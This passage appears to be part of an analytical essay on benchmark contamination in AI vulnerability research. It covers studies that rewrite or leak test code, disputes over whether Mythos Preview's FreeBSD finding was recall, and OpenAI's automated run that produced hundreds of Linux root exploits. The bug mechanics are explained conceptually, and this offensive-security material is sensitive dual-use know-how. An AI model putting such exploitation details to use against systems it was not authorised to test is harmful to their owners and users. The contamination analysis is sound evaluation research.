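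The best evidence that memory helps comes from kernel repair. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 534 kernel crashes found by syzbot. It divided the crashes by whether developers had fixed them by the end of January 2025, the stated cutoff month of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers recorded whether each patch stopped the crash, and a separate model judged whether it had the same structure and logic as the developer's fix.

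Averaged over ten attempts, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 77.8% of the older crashes and 72.9% of the newer ones, and matched the developer's fix 16.7% and 13.6% of the time. At least one of its ten patches matched the developer's fix for 33.0% of the older bugs and 26.3% of the newer ones. The paper describes this last gap as about 25%, relative to the lower figure, but the absolute gap is just under 7 points. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matched 13.3% of older fixes and 11.3% of newer ones.

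We would expect this pattern if the models remembered some of the fixes. A working patch can take many forms, but a remembered one will look like the original. With more attempts, Gemini's advantage on older bugs over newer ones shrank for stopping the crash but grew for matching the developer's patch. The two groups also had fairly similar patch sizes, and most of the older group's subsystems appeared in the newer group too.

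Still, the paper reports no significance test. The percentages imply that Gemini matched at least once on 72 of 218 older bugs and 83 of 316 newer ones, a difference with a p-value of about 0.09. The older bugs may also have had more obvious fixes. The result suggests that memory contributes modestly, perhaps a few percentage points, in models much stronger than those in CWE-Trace.

Some tests include no bugs from before the training cutoff. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, used 200 Linux and Chromium CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the release of all four open-weight language models they tested. The models did poorly and often failed to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. This result helps judge how well the models would work in practice, but without comparable older bugs, the test can't show whether memory would have raised their scores.

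### How often security research risks leakage

Many studies don't check for memory at all. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2026) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two researchers assessing each paper. The review found data leakage throughout 15 papers and in part of another five, and judged it likely in 27 more. Only ten of these 47 papers, which make up 65% of the total, discussed the problem.

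"Likely", the largest category, generally means that the test data was online before the model's cutoff, so the model could have trained on it. It doesn't mean that anyone showed that the model had trained on it, or that its score would have been lower if it hadn't.

Evertz and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. They took 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and asked seven models to complete each one from its first half. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They called this strong evidence against leakage, but it mainly rules out near-verbatim memorisation. A model could fail to complete a function and still remember what kind of flaw it had, or which check the developers added.

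The paper recommends comparing results from before and after the cutoff, but says that a significant drop on newer data may indicate the absence of leakage. This seems to be a slip, because leakage would cause such a drop.

### The shrinking supply of unseen bugs

Temporal splits are becoming harder to use on the newest models. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, stated cutoffs now reach June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for Grok 4.7's pretraining, which leaves only a few months of newer tasks. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that detect known vulnerabilities. Only three of its 300 CVEs appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.8.

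Running more models on the same few bugs doesn't make up for having so few. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark with 16 newer results in each setting, all from three CVEs that several models attempted. If one of the three is unusually hard, it lowers every model's results. The researchers therefore declined to calculate an overall rate for before and after the cutoff.

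New CVEs are plentiful, but an expert needs between 5 and 24 hours to turn one into a working test. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the job with a team of AI agents that took an average of 48 minutes per CVE. In a trial on 454 recent CVEs, 66.2% of the results passed a manual check. Huang and colleagues' kernel benchmark similarly collects new crashes every week.

Collecting bugs faster would make the newer groups larger, but it wouldn't make them comparable with the older ones. AI tools probably found many of the bugs disclosed in 2026. A newer group drawn from that year would then contain unusually many bugs that models are good at finding, which could hide any advantage models get from remembering the older ones. Matching the groups by bug type and code length would only partly solve this. Researchers can instead keep the same bugs and disguise the code, as *CheckerBench*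 did, or compare models' results on public code with their results on closed-source code they are unlikely to have read.

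## Changing, hiding or deliberately leaking the test code

Disguising the code and testing on closed-source code avoid the problems with dates. A third method is to train a model on the test items on purpose and see which scores rise.

### Rewriting code without removing the bug

A behaviour-preserving edit changes a program's text but not what the program does. For CVE-2024-41010, a tester could rename the true/false flag and the functions that set it, reformat both files, and reverse a condition and swap its two branches. The kernel would still release the object too early. A model that works through the code should find the bug in both versions, while one that recognises the original text may miss it in the edited one.

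*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) applies this idea to Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It contains 173 programs built from 42 memory-safety flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2025, 95 with a flaw and 78 with the flaw repaired. Some programs are whole software packages, while others contain only the affected file or function and whatever it needs to compile.

The software first removes all comments, because comments in repaired code sometimes name the CVE. It then applies one of three sets of edits. Neutral edits rewrite loops, add harmless comments and helper functions around the vulnerable lines, and give nearby functions and variables meaningless names. Rust-specific edits make changes such as reordering imports or multiplying a number by one. Misleading edits add false information, such as a comment that the code is safe or a function name beginning with "verified".

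The edits also have to keep the answer key correct. Adding a helper function can move the vulnerable lines further down the file, so the software tags those lines before editing and records where the tags end up. When an editing tool deletes the tags, the software searches for the exact text of the line instead, and leaves the file unchanged if that text appears more than once. This happened in 29 of the 173 programs.

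To check that the edits don't change the code's behaviour, the developers tried 17 kinds on four other packages. Of the 68 combinations, 61 compiled and passed all of the package's tests. The other seven failed to compile, and the software rejects such edits automatically.

Four models, working as agents that could read and compile the code, then had to list the vulnerable lines. A line counts as correct only if the file and line number match. The table shows each model's F1 score on the original code and how many points it gained or lost after each set of edits.

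| Model | Original score | Change, neutral edits | Change, Rust-specific edits | Change, misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | −3.5 | +0.8 | −10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | −1.1 | −2.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | +5.0 | −0.6 | −5.5 |

Neutral edits lowered the average by 0.5 points, with a margin of error from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.3-point gain. Earlier studies of related coding tasks reported drops of 24% to 49%, which would be 5 to 10 points here. The models therefore relied little on memorised text for this task. They may still have remembered something about the flaws that was little help here, because a CVE record describes what went wrong but seldom gives a line number, least of all for a trimmed-down program.

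A newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 40% on the vulnerable programs, compared with 24% to 30% for the other four. The developers tested it only on the original code, so its result can't show whether stronger models rely more on memory.

The misleading edits lowered the average by 5.6 points. This drop mainly indicates that models rely on names and comments, since the edits gave them false information as well as unfamiliar text.

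In one log, Gemini recalled a specific CVE while analysing smallvec, a package for storing short lists. It named CVE-2018-20991 and gave the advisory number, the affected version and the likely lines of code, none of which were in the prompt. Two of the benchmark's 42 flaws are in smallvec, but CVE-2018-20991 is neither of them. Gemini therefore remembered a real flaw in the right package, but possibly not the one it was supposed to find. The developers searched only a small part of the logs, so we don't know how often this happens.

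*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found clearer drops with older models. Seven models tried to repair each Java bug ten times in the original code and ten times after edits such as replacing variable names with natural synonyms. All seven did worse on the edited bugs from Defects4J, which has long been public. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 65.9% to 61.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 35.1% to 19.1%. On GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about as well after the edits as before. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by 8.7 percentage points, but on only 15 bugs.

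Part of the Defects4J drop may come from how the researchers chose the bugs. They kept only those a model had repaired at least once in the original code, so lucky successes inflate the original repair rate. Suppose a model repairs a certain bug 10% of the time, whether or not the code is edited. If we count only the sets of ten attempts that include a success, its average rate on the original code is 0.10 / (1 − 0.90¹⁰), or about 15%. The rate then seems to drop 5 points after the edits, even though they had no effect. This could explain much of StarCoder2's drop, from 13.9% to 6.1%. It can't fully explain Llama's 16-point drop, because with ten attempts the inflation never exceeds 10 points.

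For the four open models, the researchers also compared the drops with negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more familiar text. The drops were largest for the most familiar bugs, as we would expect if the models remembered them. For three of the four models, however, the drops grew again for the least familiar bugs. Small changes seem to hurt performance on unfamiliar code too, so a drop after editing doesn't prove that a model remembered the bug.

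### Code that was never public

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) used 35 flaws from Teamscale, a commercial tool for monitoring software quality. Its maker, CQSE, has never published the tool's code, which is more than 1.7 million lines long. For comparison, the paper also used 100 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each from a different open-source Java project.

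Each model received the files that the developers' fix had changed and had to name the methods that needed repair. Naming even one of the right methods counted as finding the flaw. Any other vulnerability the model reported counted as a false alarm.

| Model | Precision, open source | Precision, Teamscale | p-value for precision | F1, open source | F1, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 22% | 0.0002 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
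| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 62% | 36% | 0.0002 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

On average, F1 was about 20 points lower on Teamscale than on the open-source code, and precision was 34% compared with 56%. The drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the five models.

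We would expect this if the models remembered the public flaws, but the Teamscale flaws may be harder or different. All 35 come from one product, which Dozono and colleagues acknowledge could be an outlier. The p-values apply to the difference between these two collections, not between public and private code in general. An earlier study they cite tested models on completing and summarising open and closed code. The models did worse on closed C++ code, but there was no significant difference for C#.

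The types of flaw differ more than the paper's categories suggest. The researchers sorted the flaws into access control and injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as commands or code. F1 fell by an average of 27 points for access control and 16 for injection. But all 46 open-source access-control flaws are path traversal, in which a file name leads outside the permitted folder. The Teamscale flaws have no CWE labels, so its access-control group could include quite different problems, such as a missing permission check. Detecting a missing check requires information about who should have permission, which the supplied files may not provide.

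On injection flaws, GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale (0.67) than on open-source code (0.63), though Teamscale supplied only ten of them.

Dozono and colleagues also split the open-source flaws by date, into 81 CVEs recorded before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. All five models had a lower F1 on the newer group, by 5 to 26 points, but only o3-mini's drop was significant. GPT-4o's recall also fell significantly. They call the result inconclusive.

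The choice of date also makes this split very little use for measuring memory. The models' cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024, and only one of the 19 newer CVEs dates from 2024, so the models could have read about most of the newer group as well.

Private code is useful for this purpose only while it stays private. Dozono and colleagues didn't publish the Teamscale flaws but offer them to individual research groups. Testing a commercial model means sending the code to its vendor, so the researchers used only vendors that had contracts with CQSE.

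### Training on the answers

*RUSTMIZAN* produced models that had memorised the answers by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the benchmark's original programs and answers, going through the whole set ten times. This lets us see how a model scores when it has memorised the answers, which we can't learn from rewriting the test code or using private code.

The table shows the results for the two Qwen models. "Detection" is the share of programs correctly labelled vulnerable or safe, and the other rows are F1 scores.

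| Score | Qwen3, clean | Qwen3, leaked | Qwen3, leaked, misleading edits | Qwen2.5, clean | Qwen2.5, leaked | Qwen2.5, leaked, misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50.9 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Weakness type | 5.5 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 2.5 | 89.5 | 86.8 |
| Functions | 11.7 | 71.6 | 61.4 | 3.5 | 82.1 | 50.0 |
| Lines | 9.0 | 69.1 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 78.7 | 1.8 |

Leaking the test code greatly raised every score. Misleading edits made the line scores fall sharply but did not lower detection. Neutral edits lowered the line scores similarly, to 17.7 for Qwen3 and 7.5 for Qwen2.5.

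The likely reason is that the edits changed only some of the answers. Renaming a program's variables doesn't change whether it is vulnerable or what type of weakness it has, so a model that recognises the program from the rest of its text can repeat both answers. But inserting or deleting lines changes the line numbers further down the file, so a remembered number becomes wrong even if the model recognises the program.

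Moved line numbers may not be the whole explanation. The Rust-specific version also had its comments stripped and some lines added, yet Qwen2.5 still scored 58.8 on lines. The neutral and misleading edits are concentrated around the vulnerable lines, so they may also have disguised the text the model used to find those lines.

Llama behaved differently. Its detection score rose from 49.2% to 80.8% with the leak but fell to 65.6% after misleading edits. The clean Llama scored higher, at 70.3%, on the same edited programs. The percentages imply that the developers left some programs out of the scores, so small differences between these models mean little.

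The Qwen results show that a rewriting test can easily miss a leak. A tester who looked only at detection would find no drop and might conclude that the model had never seen the answers, even though it had been trained on them ten times.

Ten passes is also far more exposure than a benchmark page would normally get in pretraining. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes a milder experiment that mixed five copies of the test questions into pretraining. Scores jumped at first, then returned to the level of a clean model as pretraining continued. Later fine-tuning on the same kind of task could restore some of the advantage. The leaked Qwen models are therefore useful for seeing which scores memorised answers affect, but they are a poor guide to how much memorisation inflates the scores of frontier models.

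### Comparing the drop with a clean model's

Rewriting can lower a score because the model loses a memory or because the new version is harder to read. To separate the two, a tester can measure the same drop in a clean model, one that has not seen the test:

effect of remembered text = (original − altered, leaked model) − (original − altered, clean model)

Suppose the leaked model scores 80% on the original code and 55% on the altered code, while the clean model scores 50% and 42%. The clean model has no memory of the test code, so its 8-point drop comes from the rewriting itself. The leaked model drops 25 points, and the additional 17 come from memory that the rewriting disrupted.

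A model can still benefit from memorizing test code after the code is altered. In this example, the model trained on the leaked code still scores 13 points higher than the clean one on the altered code. If the two models differ only in the leak, the leak added 30 points to the original score, and comparing scores on the original and altered code detects 17 of them.

After the misleading edits, the clean version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.7 on lines and 46.5% on detection.

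- For lines, the result is (78.7 − 1.8) − (6.3 − 0.7) = 71.3 points, nearly all of the 72.4 points that the leak added.
- For detection, it is (100.0 − 100.0) − (52.7 − 46.5) = −6.2 points, although the leak added 47.3.

Some of the increase in score probably did not come from memorizing particular programs, because fine-tuning also taught the model what kind of answer the test requires. A model fine-tuned on other vulnerabilities in the same format would be a better comparison.

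Questions in plain language show a similar problem. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) leaked 100 school maths questions into the fine-tuning data of four models. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. A test that compares originals with paraphrases would detect only the 6-point difference, and the researchers estimate that it would miss 76% of the leak's effect, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 113%. The share could differ for code, but the Qwen detection scores suggest it can be just as high.

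Without a clean model for comparison, a tester can make the opposite mistake and attribute a whole drop in score to memory when paraphrasing caused some of it. Opoku and Banahene cite a study of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, in which paraphrasing alone lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 points.

More elaborate rewriting doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, deliberately leaked five general-knowledge, reasoning and maths tests to ten models and tried 20 ways of changing the questions. No single method resisted the leak significantly better than the unchanged questions on all five tests. They compared answers question by question because equal totals can hide changes. A model that gets the first two of five questions right before the rewriting and the last two afterwards scores 40% both times,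 even though the rewriting has changed what the test measures.

For frontier models, the main obstacle is finding a clean model. Nobody outside the companies that build these models has a copy of GPT-5.4 that wasn't trained on text about public vulnerabilities. An older model may be clean, but it is also weaker, and if it scores close to zero, its score can't fall much further.

Private code avoids this problem. No model can remember it, so any drop in score after rewriting it must come from the rewriting. Opoku and Banahene use unpublished questions in this way. Dozono and colleagues could have rewritten both their open-source and Teamscale collections and tested the same model on each. If the open-source score fell by 15 points and the Teamscale score by 5, the extra 10 points would suggest memory, even if the Teamscale flaws were harder to begin with. The comparison would still assume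 that rewriting alone lowers scores by about the same amount in both collections.

### Finding duplicates in the training data

Testers who have access to the training data can check it directly for leaked test material. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tests built from public vulnerability databases. The method looks for training records that nearly duplicate test records, filters out standard wording, and weights training records by their similarity to the test.

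A simple version would split each record into overlapping runs of five words. If two records contain 50 distinct runs in total and share 40, their similarity is 40/50, or 0.8. The training record might then get only 0.2 times the normal weight. Without the filter, the stock opening of kernel CVE records would make unrelated records look like near-duplicates.

Mahmud and colleagues found that overlap between training and test records raised scores, and that the gain disappeared on test records with no overlap. They also deliberately added test records to the training data and traced the score inflation to two separate mechanisms. Their method also applies statistical tests to a model's answers and flags results that are inconsistent with genuine reasoning at that level of accuracy.

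The weighting works for a model that the tester is about to train or fine-tune. It can't correct a finished model such as Claude or GPT, because the tester can't see the training data or change how much each record counted. The tests on a model's answers need less access and can flag a suspicious score, but the tester can't use them to work out what the score should have been.

When a model's training data is open, a tester can at least measure its overlap with the test. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that The Stack v2, StarCoder2's training collection, contains between 62% and 79% of the fixes in each of six well-known bug collections, including 72% of those in Defects4J. Removing those bugs from Defects4J would leave about 235 of 835, and the remaining bugs might well be unusual ones that few people had copied.

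Even then, the model's training data might still describe the remaining bugs. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions. For example, Borkmann explained CVE-2024-41010 in ordinary English. A program that compares code with code would not match that explanation to the faulty function, but a model trained on it could have learned what was wrong.

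## Finding new bugs that resemble old ones

Testers can also avoid remembered answers by asking a model to find bugs that nobody has reported. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days for this reason and concluded that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

An unreported bug can still very closely resemble a recorded one. For example, other developers may have fixed the same mistake years earlier in another copy of the same function. A model that remembers the fixed copy could find the new bug by noticing that the fix is missing. One of the findings Anthropic chose to showcase resembles a recorded bug this closely.

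### CVE-2026-4747 and the Kerberos fix of 2007

CVE-2026-4747 is a stack buffer overflow, one of the best-documented bug classes. It is in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, in the kernel code that authenticates requests to the file server. According to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's public record of the finding, a function sets aside 128 bytes of memory and fills the first 32 with header fields. It then copies in a credential sent by the client without checking that the credential fits into the remaining 96 bytes. The only limit on the credential's size, set in another file, is 400 bytes, so up to 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory.

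The faulty FreeBSD code shares an origin with code in MIT Kerberos, a widely used system for proving identity on a network. Kerberos had nearly the same error (CVE-2007-3999), which its developers fixed in 2007 by adding a length check. FreeBSD adopted the faulty version in November 2008, about a year after that fix became public, and kept it for more than 17 years. Anthropic reported the flaw on 19 March 2026, and FreeBSD released a patch within a week.

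### The case for retrieval

The bluntest criticism of the finding comes from flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), which calls the discovery "actually just retrieval". The post argues that Mythos Preview's training data contains the 2007 fix, that FreeBSD's function is the same code without that fix, and that the model therefore only had to match the two.

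The post asserts that the fix was in the training data but doesn't show it. It very probably was, because advisories, CVE databases and later copies of the Kerberos source had all been public for years. It is less certain that the model retained the fix, since models seem to remember little about the typical CVE. The model may have learned the repaired function better than the CVE record, because every later copy of Kerberos contains that function. In that case, it could have detected that a check was missing without recalling any vulnerability.

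Finding the bug took more than retrieval. Even if the model remembered the fix, it still had to connect FreeBSD's function with the one in Kerberos, find the 400-byte limit in the other file, and establish that the kernel copies the credential before verifying it.

The FreeBSD search covered hundreds of kernel files over several hours. Carlini and colleagues put the source code and a running copy of the system in a container with no internet access, so the model could not look up the Kerberos advisory. Their method was much like the one the Ptaceks described, with a short request for each file and a second check of every report. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then examined the files, starting with the highest-rated, and tested possible bugs on the running system.

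The flyingpenguin post argues that people had narrowed the search by pointing the system at the authentication code. But according to the post's own summary of an email from Carlini, he had written the search system for Linux, then built a FreeBSD environment and swapped it in. A person chose FreeBSD, but nothing in the summary indicates that anyone chose the file.

Anyone who read FreeBSD's code after 2008 could also have known about the Kerberos fix, yet the flaw stayed in place. If that precedent made the bug obvious, someone should have reported it much sooner. Most likely, few people ever compared the two programs. Even the email reporting the flaw to FreeBSD called it the kind of bug that "would have been caught" and described Carlini as "a bit uneasy" about having missed something. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a model can check even the files people skip because they assume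 someone else has already looked.

There is little direct evidence about what the model remembered. Neither Anthropic's launch post nor its record of the flaw mentions CVE-2007-3999 or reproduces the model's reasoning during the search. The record's proposed fix makes the memory area large enough for the biggest permitted credential, whereas the Kerberos developers had added a length check. A model copying the 2007 repair would probably have proposed the check. But Carlini wrote the email recommending the larger area, so the model may not have chosen that fix. A transcript of the search could prove recall if it mentioned Kerberos, but the model could have recalled the old flaw without mentioning it.

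The post also undermines its own argument. It calls the flaw a textbook overflow and stresses that small, cheap models can detect it. If the error is that plain from the code, Mythos Preview could have found it without remembering the 2007 fix.

The case shows pattern transfer, because the model recognised a documented kind of error in code that nobody had publicly marked as faulty, while searching a large system. It is unclear how closely the remembered pattern matched the bug. Even though the bug was a zero-day, the model may have worked from general knowledge of unchecked copies, learned from thousands of programs, or from a repaired version of almost the same function.

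### One supplied function or a whole kernel

The evidence about small models comes from AISLE, a company that sells automated bug-finding and so has an interest in the result. AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. The company gave eight inexpensive models the vulnerable FreeBSD function and asked each for a security assessment in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time.

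One of the eight models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is not open-weight, though critics often describe all eight that way. At least two, DeepSeek R1 and Codestral 2508, date from 2025 and could not have learned about CVE-2026-4747 in training. All eight could have learned about CVE-2007-3999, so the test can't show whether a precedent helped.

The prompt also made the bug much easier to find. It included the right function out of a whole operating system, along with notes that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming message. The model only had to compare that length with the space available. Fort acknowledges that results on supplied code are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in an unaided search.

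After a reader reported that GPT-OSS-20b also called the repaired function vulnerable, AISLE tested seven of the models on both the original and repaired versions, mostly three times each. The table shows how often each model correctly called the repaired version safe. The last column gives AISLE's grade for a separate task, which was to explain the OpenBSD flaw discussed below.

| Model | Repaired FreeBSD function called safe | OpenBSD flaw, grade |
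|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |

The models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the vulnerable version, but also in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired one. Their most common mistake was to argue that a negative length could pass the new check, when the code stores the length as a number that can't be negative. The correct detections still reflected some analysis of the code, since seven of the eight models in the original test calculated that 96 bytes remained. The eighth, DeepSeek R1, got 88 by counting two of the header fields twice. Fort calls 88 more precise, but Anthropic's record includes those fields in the 32-byte header and also gives 96.

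False alarms become overwhelming when a search covers thousands of functions. Suppose a model scans 5,000 kernel functions, one of which contains the flaw, and always recognises the flawed one. If it also wrongly flags 68% of the safe functions, the rate in AISLE's test, it produces about 3,400 false reports. That rate is too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the test used freshly repaired functions, which look unusually similar to vulnerable ones. But even a 2% rate would produce about 100 false reports. A practical search therefore also needs a way to check the reports, such as running the code to see whether it crashes.

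AISLE has published its own search pipeline, which found the FreeBSD flaw with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano for under $100. That is better evidence than the single-function test because a pipeline also has to examine code that isn't vulnerable. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar tried the pipeline with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B on about 50 files of the relevant subsystem. Both models had recognised the flaw in the function AISLE supplied, but at first they seemed to miss it in the larger search.

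### A flaw without an obvious twin

Carlini and colleagues describe a harder example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the data it sends. Under an extension proposed in 1996, a receiver can report separate ranges of data that have arrived, so the sender resends only what is missing. OpenBSD added the extension in 1998, with code that kept a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, an omission that was usually harmless on its own.

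The second mistake was that the code compared positions by subtracting one from the other, which gives the wrong answer when they are extremely far apart. Because the code didn't check the start of a range, that start could be far enough away to pass two tests that should never both succeed. The kernel would then delete the only gap in its list and try to attach a new one to it, and the machine would crash.

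A missing check, an integer overflow and the use of a null pointer are all familiar bugs. But knowing these bug classes isn't enough to see how they connect, which is the hard part. The missing check makes the overflow possible, and together they reach code that otherwise could not run.

Carlini and colleagues do not mention an earlier version of the OpenBSD flaw. One could still exist, because every major operating system adopted the same TCP extension and other programmers may have made similar mistakes. The OpenBSD flaw is still better evidence of reasoning than the FreeBSD one, because it has no known precedent as close as the Kerberos fix and finding it takes several steps that depend on one another.

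AISLE's results fit this reading. All eight models found the FreeBSD overflow in the supplied code, but only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole OpenBSD flaw, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. DeepSeek R1 identified the null pointer but ruled out the numbers wrapping around. Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Still, the OpenBSD flaw might simply be harder. A fair comparison would need bugs of similar difficulty that differ only in whether they have a close precedent.

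Anthropic found this flaw in a search of OpenBSD that took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### Searching for relatives on purpose

*Variant analysis* is the search for bugs similar to a known one. A researcher starts with a past vulnerability or its fix, describes the underlying mistake in general terms, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. For CVE-2007-3999, the description might be "the code copies data into a fixed-size space without checking that the length chosen by the client fits". Searching related network code for that pattern could have led to FreeBSD's function at any time after November 2008.

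In an early case from 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Big Sleep's developers had put recent changes to SQLite in the prompt and asked the agent to look for similar problems that remained in the code. The SQLite developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

If the prompt describes a similar past bug, success shows only that the model can apply an example it has just read. Without such an example, the model has to rely on its weights or on the project's own files. Heelan's prompt to o3 falls in between, because it named a bug class but described no past bug.

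By June 2026, variant analysis had become largely automatic. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a pipeline that the security firm Trail of Bits built with OpenAI's models. It extracts the pattern behind each historical CVE and searches other projects for it. Other agents then judge whether each candidate is a real flaw and whether someone has already reported it. Trail of Bits engineers check the remaining candidates by hand, because the models still produce many false positives.

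Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this work, which turned up many additional issues. OpenAI gives no separate count for the pipeline and doesn't compare the results with a search by the same models without the old CVEs. That comparison would measure how much providing the old CVEs helps. A large benefit would suggest that models either don't remember most of these CVEs or don't think of the relevant one when it would be useful.

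The same project also gave identical inputs to different implementations of one protocol and compared their behaviour. If they behave differently, one of them often has a bug. Here again, the clue comes from the other implementation, which the model doesn't need to remember. Kerberos and FreeBSD would have been a natural pair, because after 2007 one rejected an oversized credential and the other copied it.

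The age of the code matters here too. FreeBSD's faulty code had been public since 2008, so Mythos Preview had probably trained on it many times. But in Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI's researchers found three exploitable flaws that the developers fixed within days of introducing them. No model could have trained on code that new, though it could have applied patterns learned from older versions of the engine and hundreds of earlier bugs in it.

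### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest search so far covered the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that finds flaws, confirms them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. In one run, the pipeline confirmed and patched 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

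The run took place in October, with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the count at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in isolated test machines | 1,724 |
| Working exploits for full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

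The run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its normal protections on. Human researchers reviewed the findings before sending reports and proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

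These results are strong evidence that the system can find real flaws, because a working exploit is hard to dismiss as a false alarm. They are much weaker evidence about what the model remembers. OpenAI's outline divides the discovery stage between "scout" and "analyst" agents, but neither Radar Digital nor Slashdot reports what those agents received. They may have had only the kernel source, or they may also have had its change history, a list of past CVEs or patterns like those in the Trail of Bits pipeline. With any of these additions, the agents could have found a flaw that resembles an old one by using the supplied material rather than knowledge stored in the model's weights.

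These accounts also don't give the number of flaws with a close precedent. Grouping exploits that were variants of each other or needed the same fix reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws. But two flaws can need separate fixes and still be the same mistake made in two drivers, so a thousand flaws might represent anything from a few dozen repeated patterns to a thousand different ideas.

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were also under public discussion. Radar Digital puts the number at 299 (32%) after ten days of searching and analysis. By then the kernel already contained fixes for 61 others, and developers were preparing patches for 43 more. If these groups don't overlap, 403 of the 948 flaws (43%) were under public discussion, already fixed or being patched.

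The count of 299 doesn't show that OpenAI's model merely rediscovered a third of the flaws it found, because it describes the situation after the run. Some of the discussion may have followed OpenAI's own reports, and kernel developers also found some of the flaws independently. To assess recall, we need to know how many flaws were public before the model's training cutoff, and 299 is a poor guide to that number. A flaw that became public in October, when the model was already searching for it, can't have been in the training data.

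For a rough comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 flaws of the same kind in July for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many, even though developers had spent three more months repairing the kernel. The newer model may have read more recent CVE records, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the increase. Better analysis, a better pipeline and longer searches are all more plausible explanations, though the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

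OpenAI also reported at least ten new techniques for exploiting flaws that had already been found, rather than new kinds of flaw. The company examined a sample of the exploits and counted a technique as new if the outside experts it consulted didn't know it. Radar Digital gives the sample size as 166, the same as July's total, so one of the figures may be a mistake. OpenAI has withheld the details for security reasons, so other researchers can't compare the techniques with older work.

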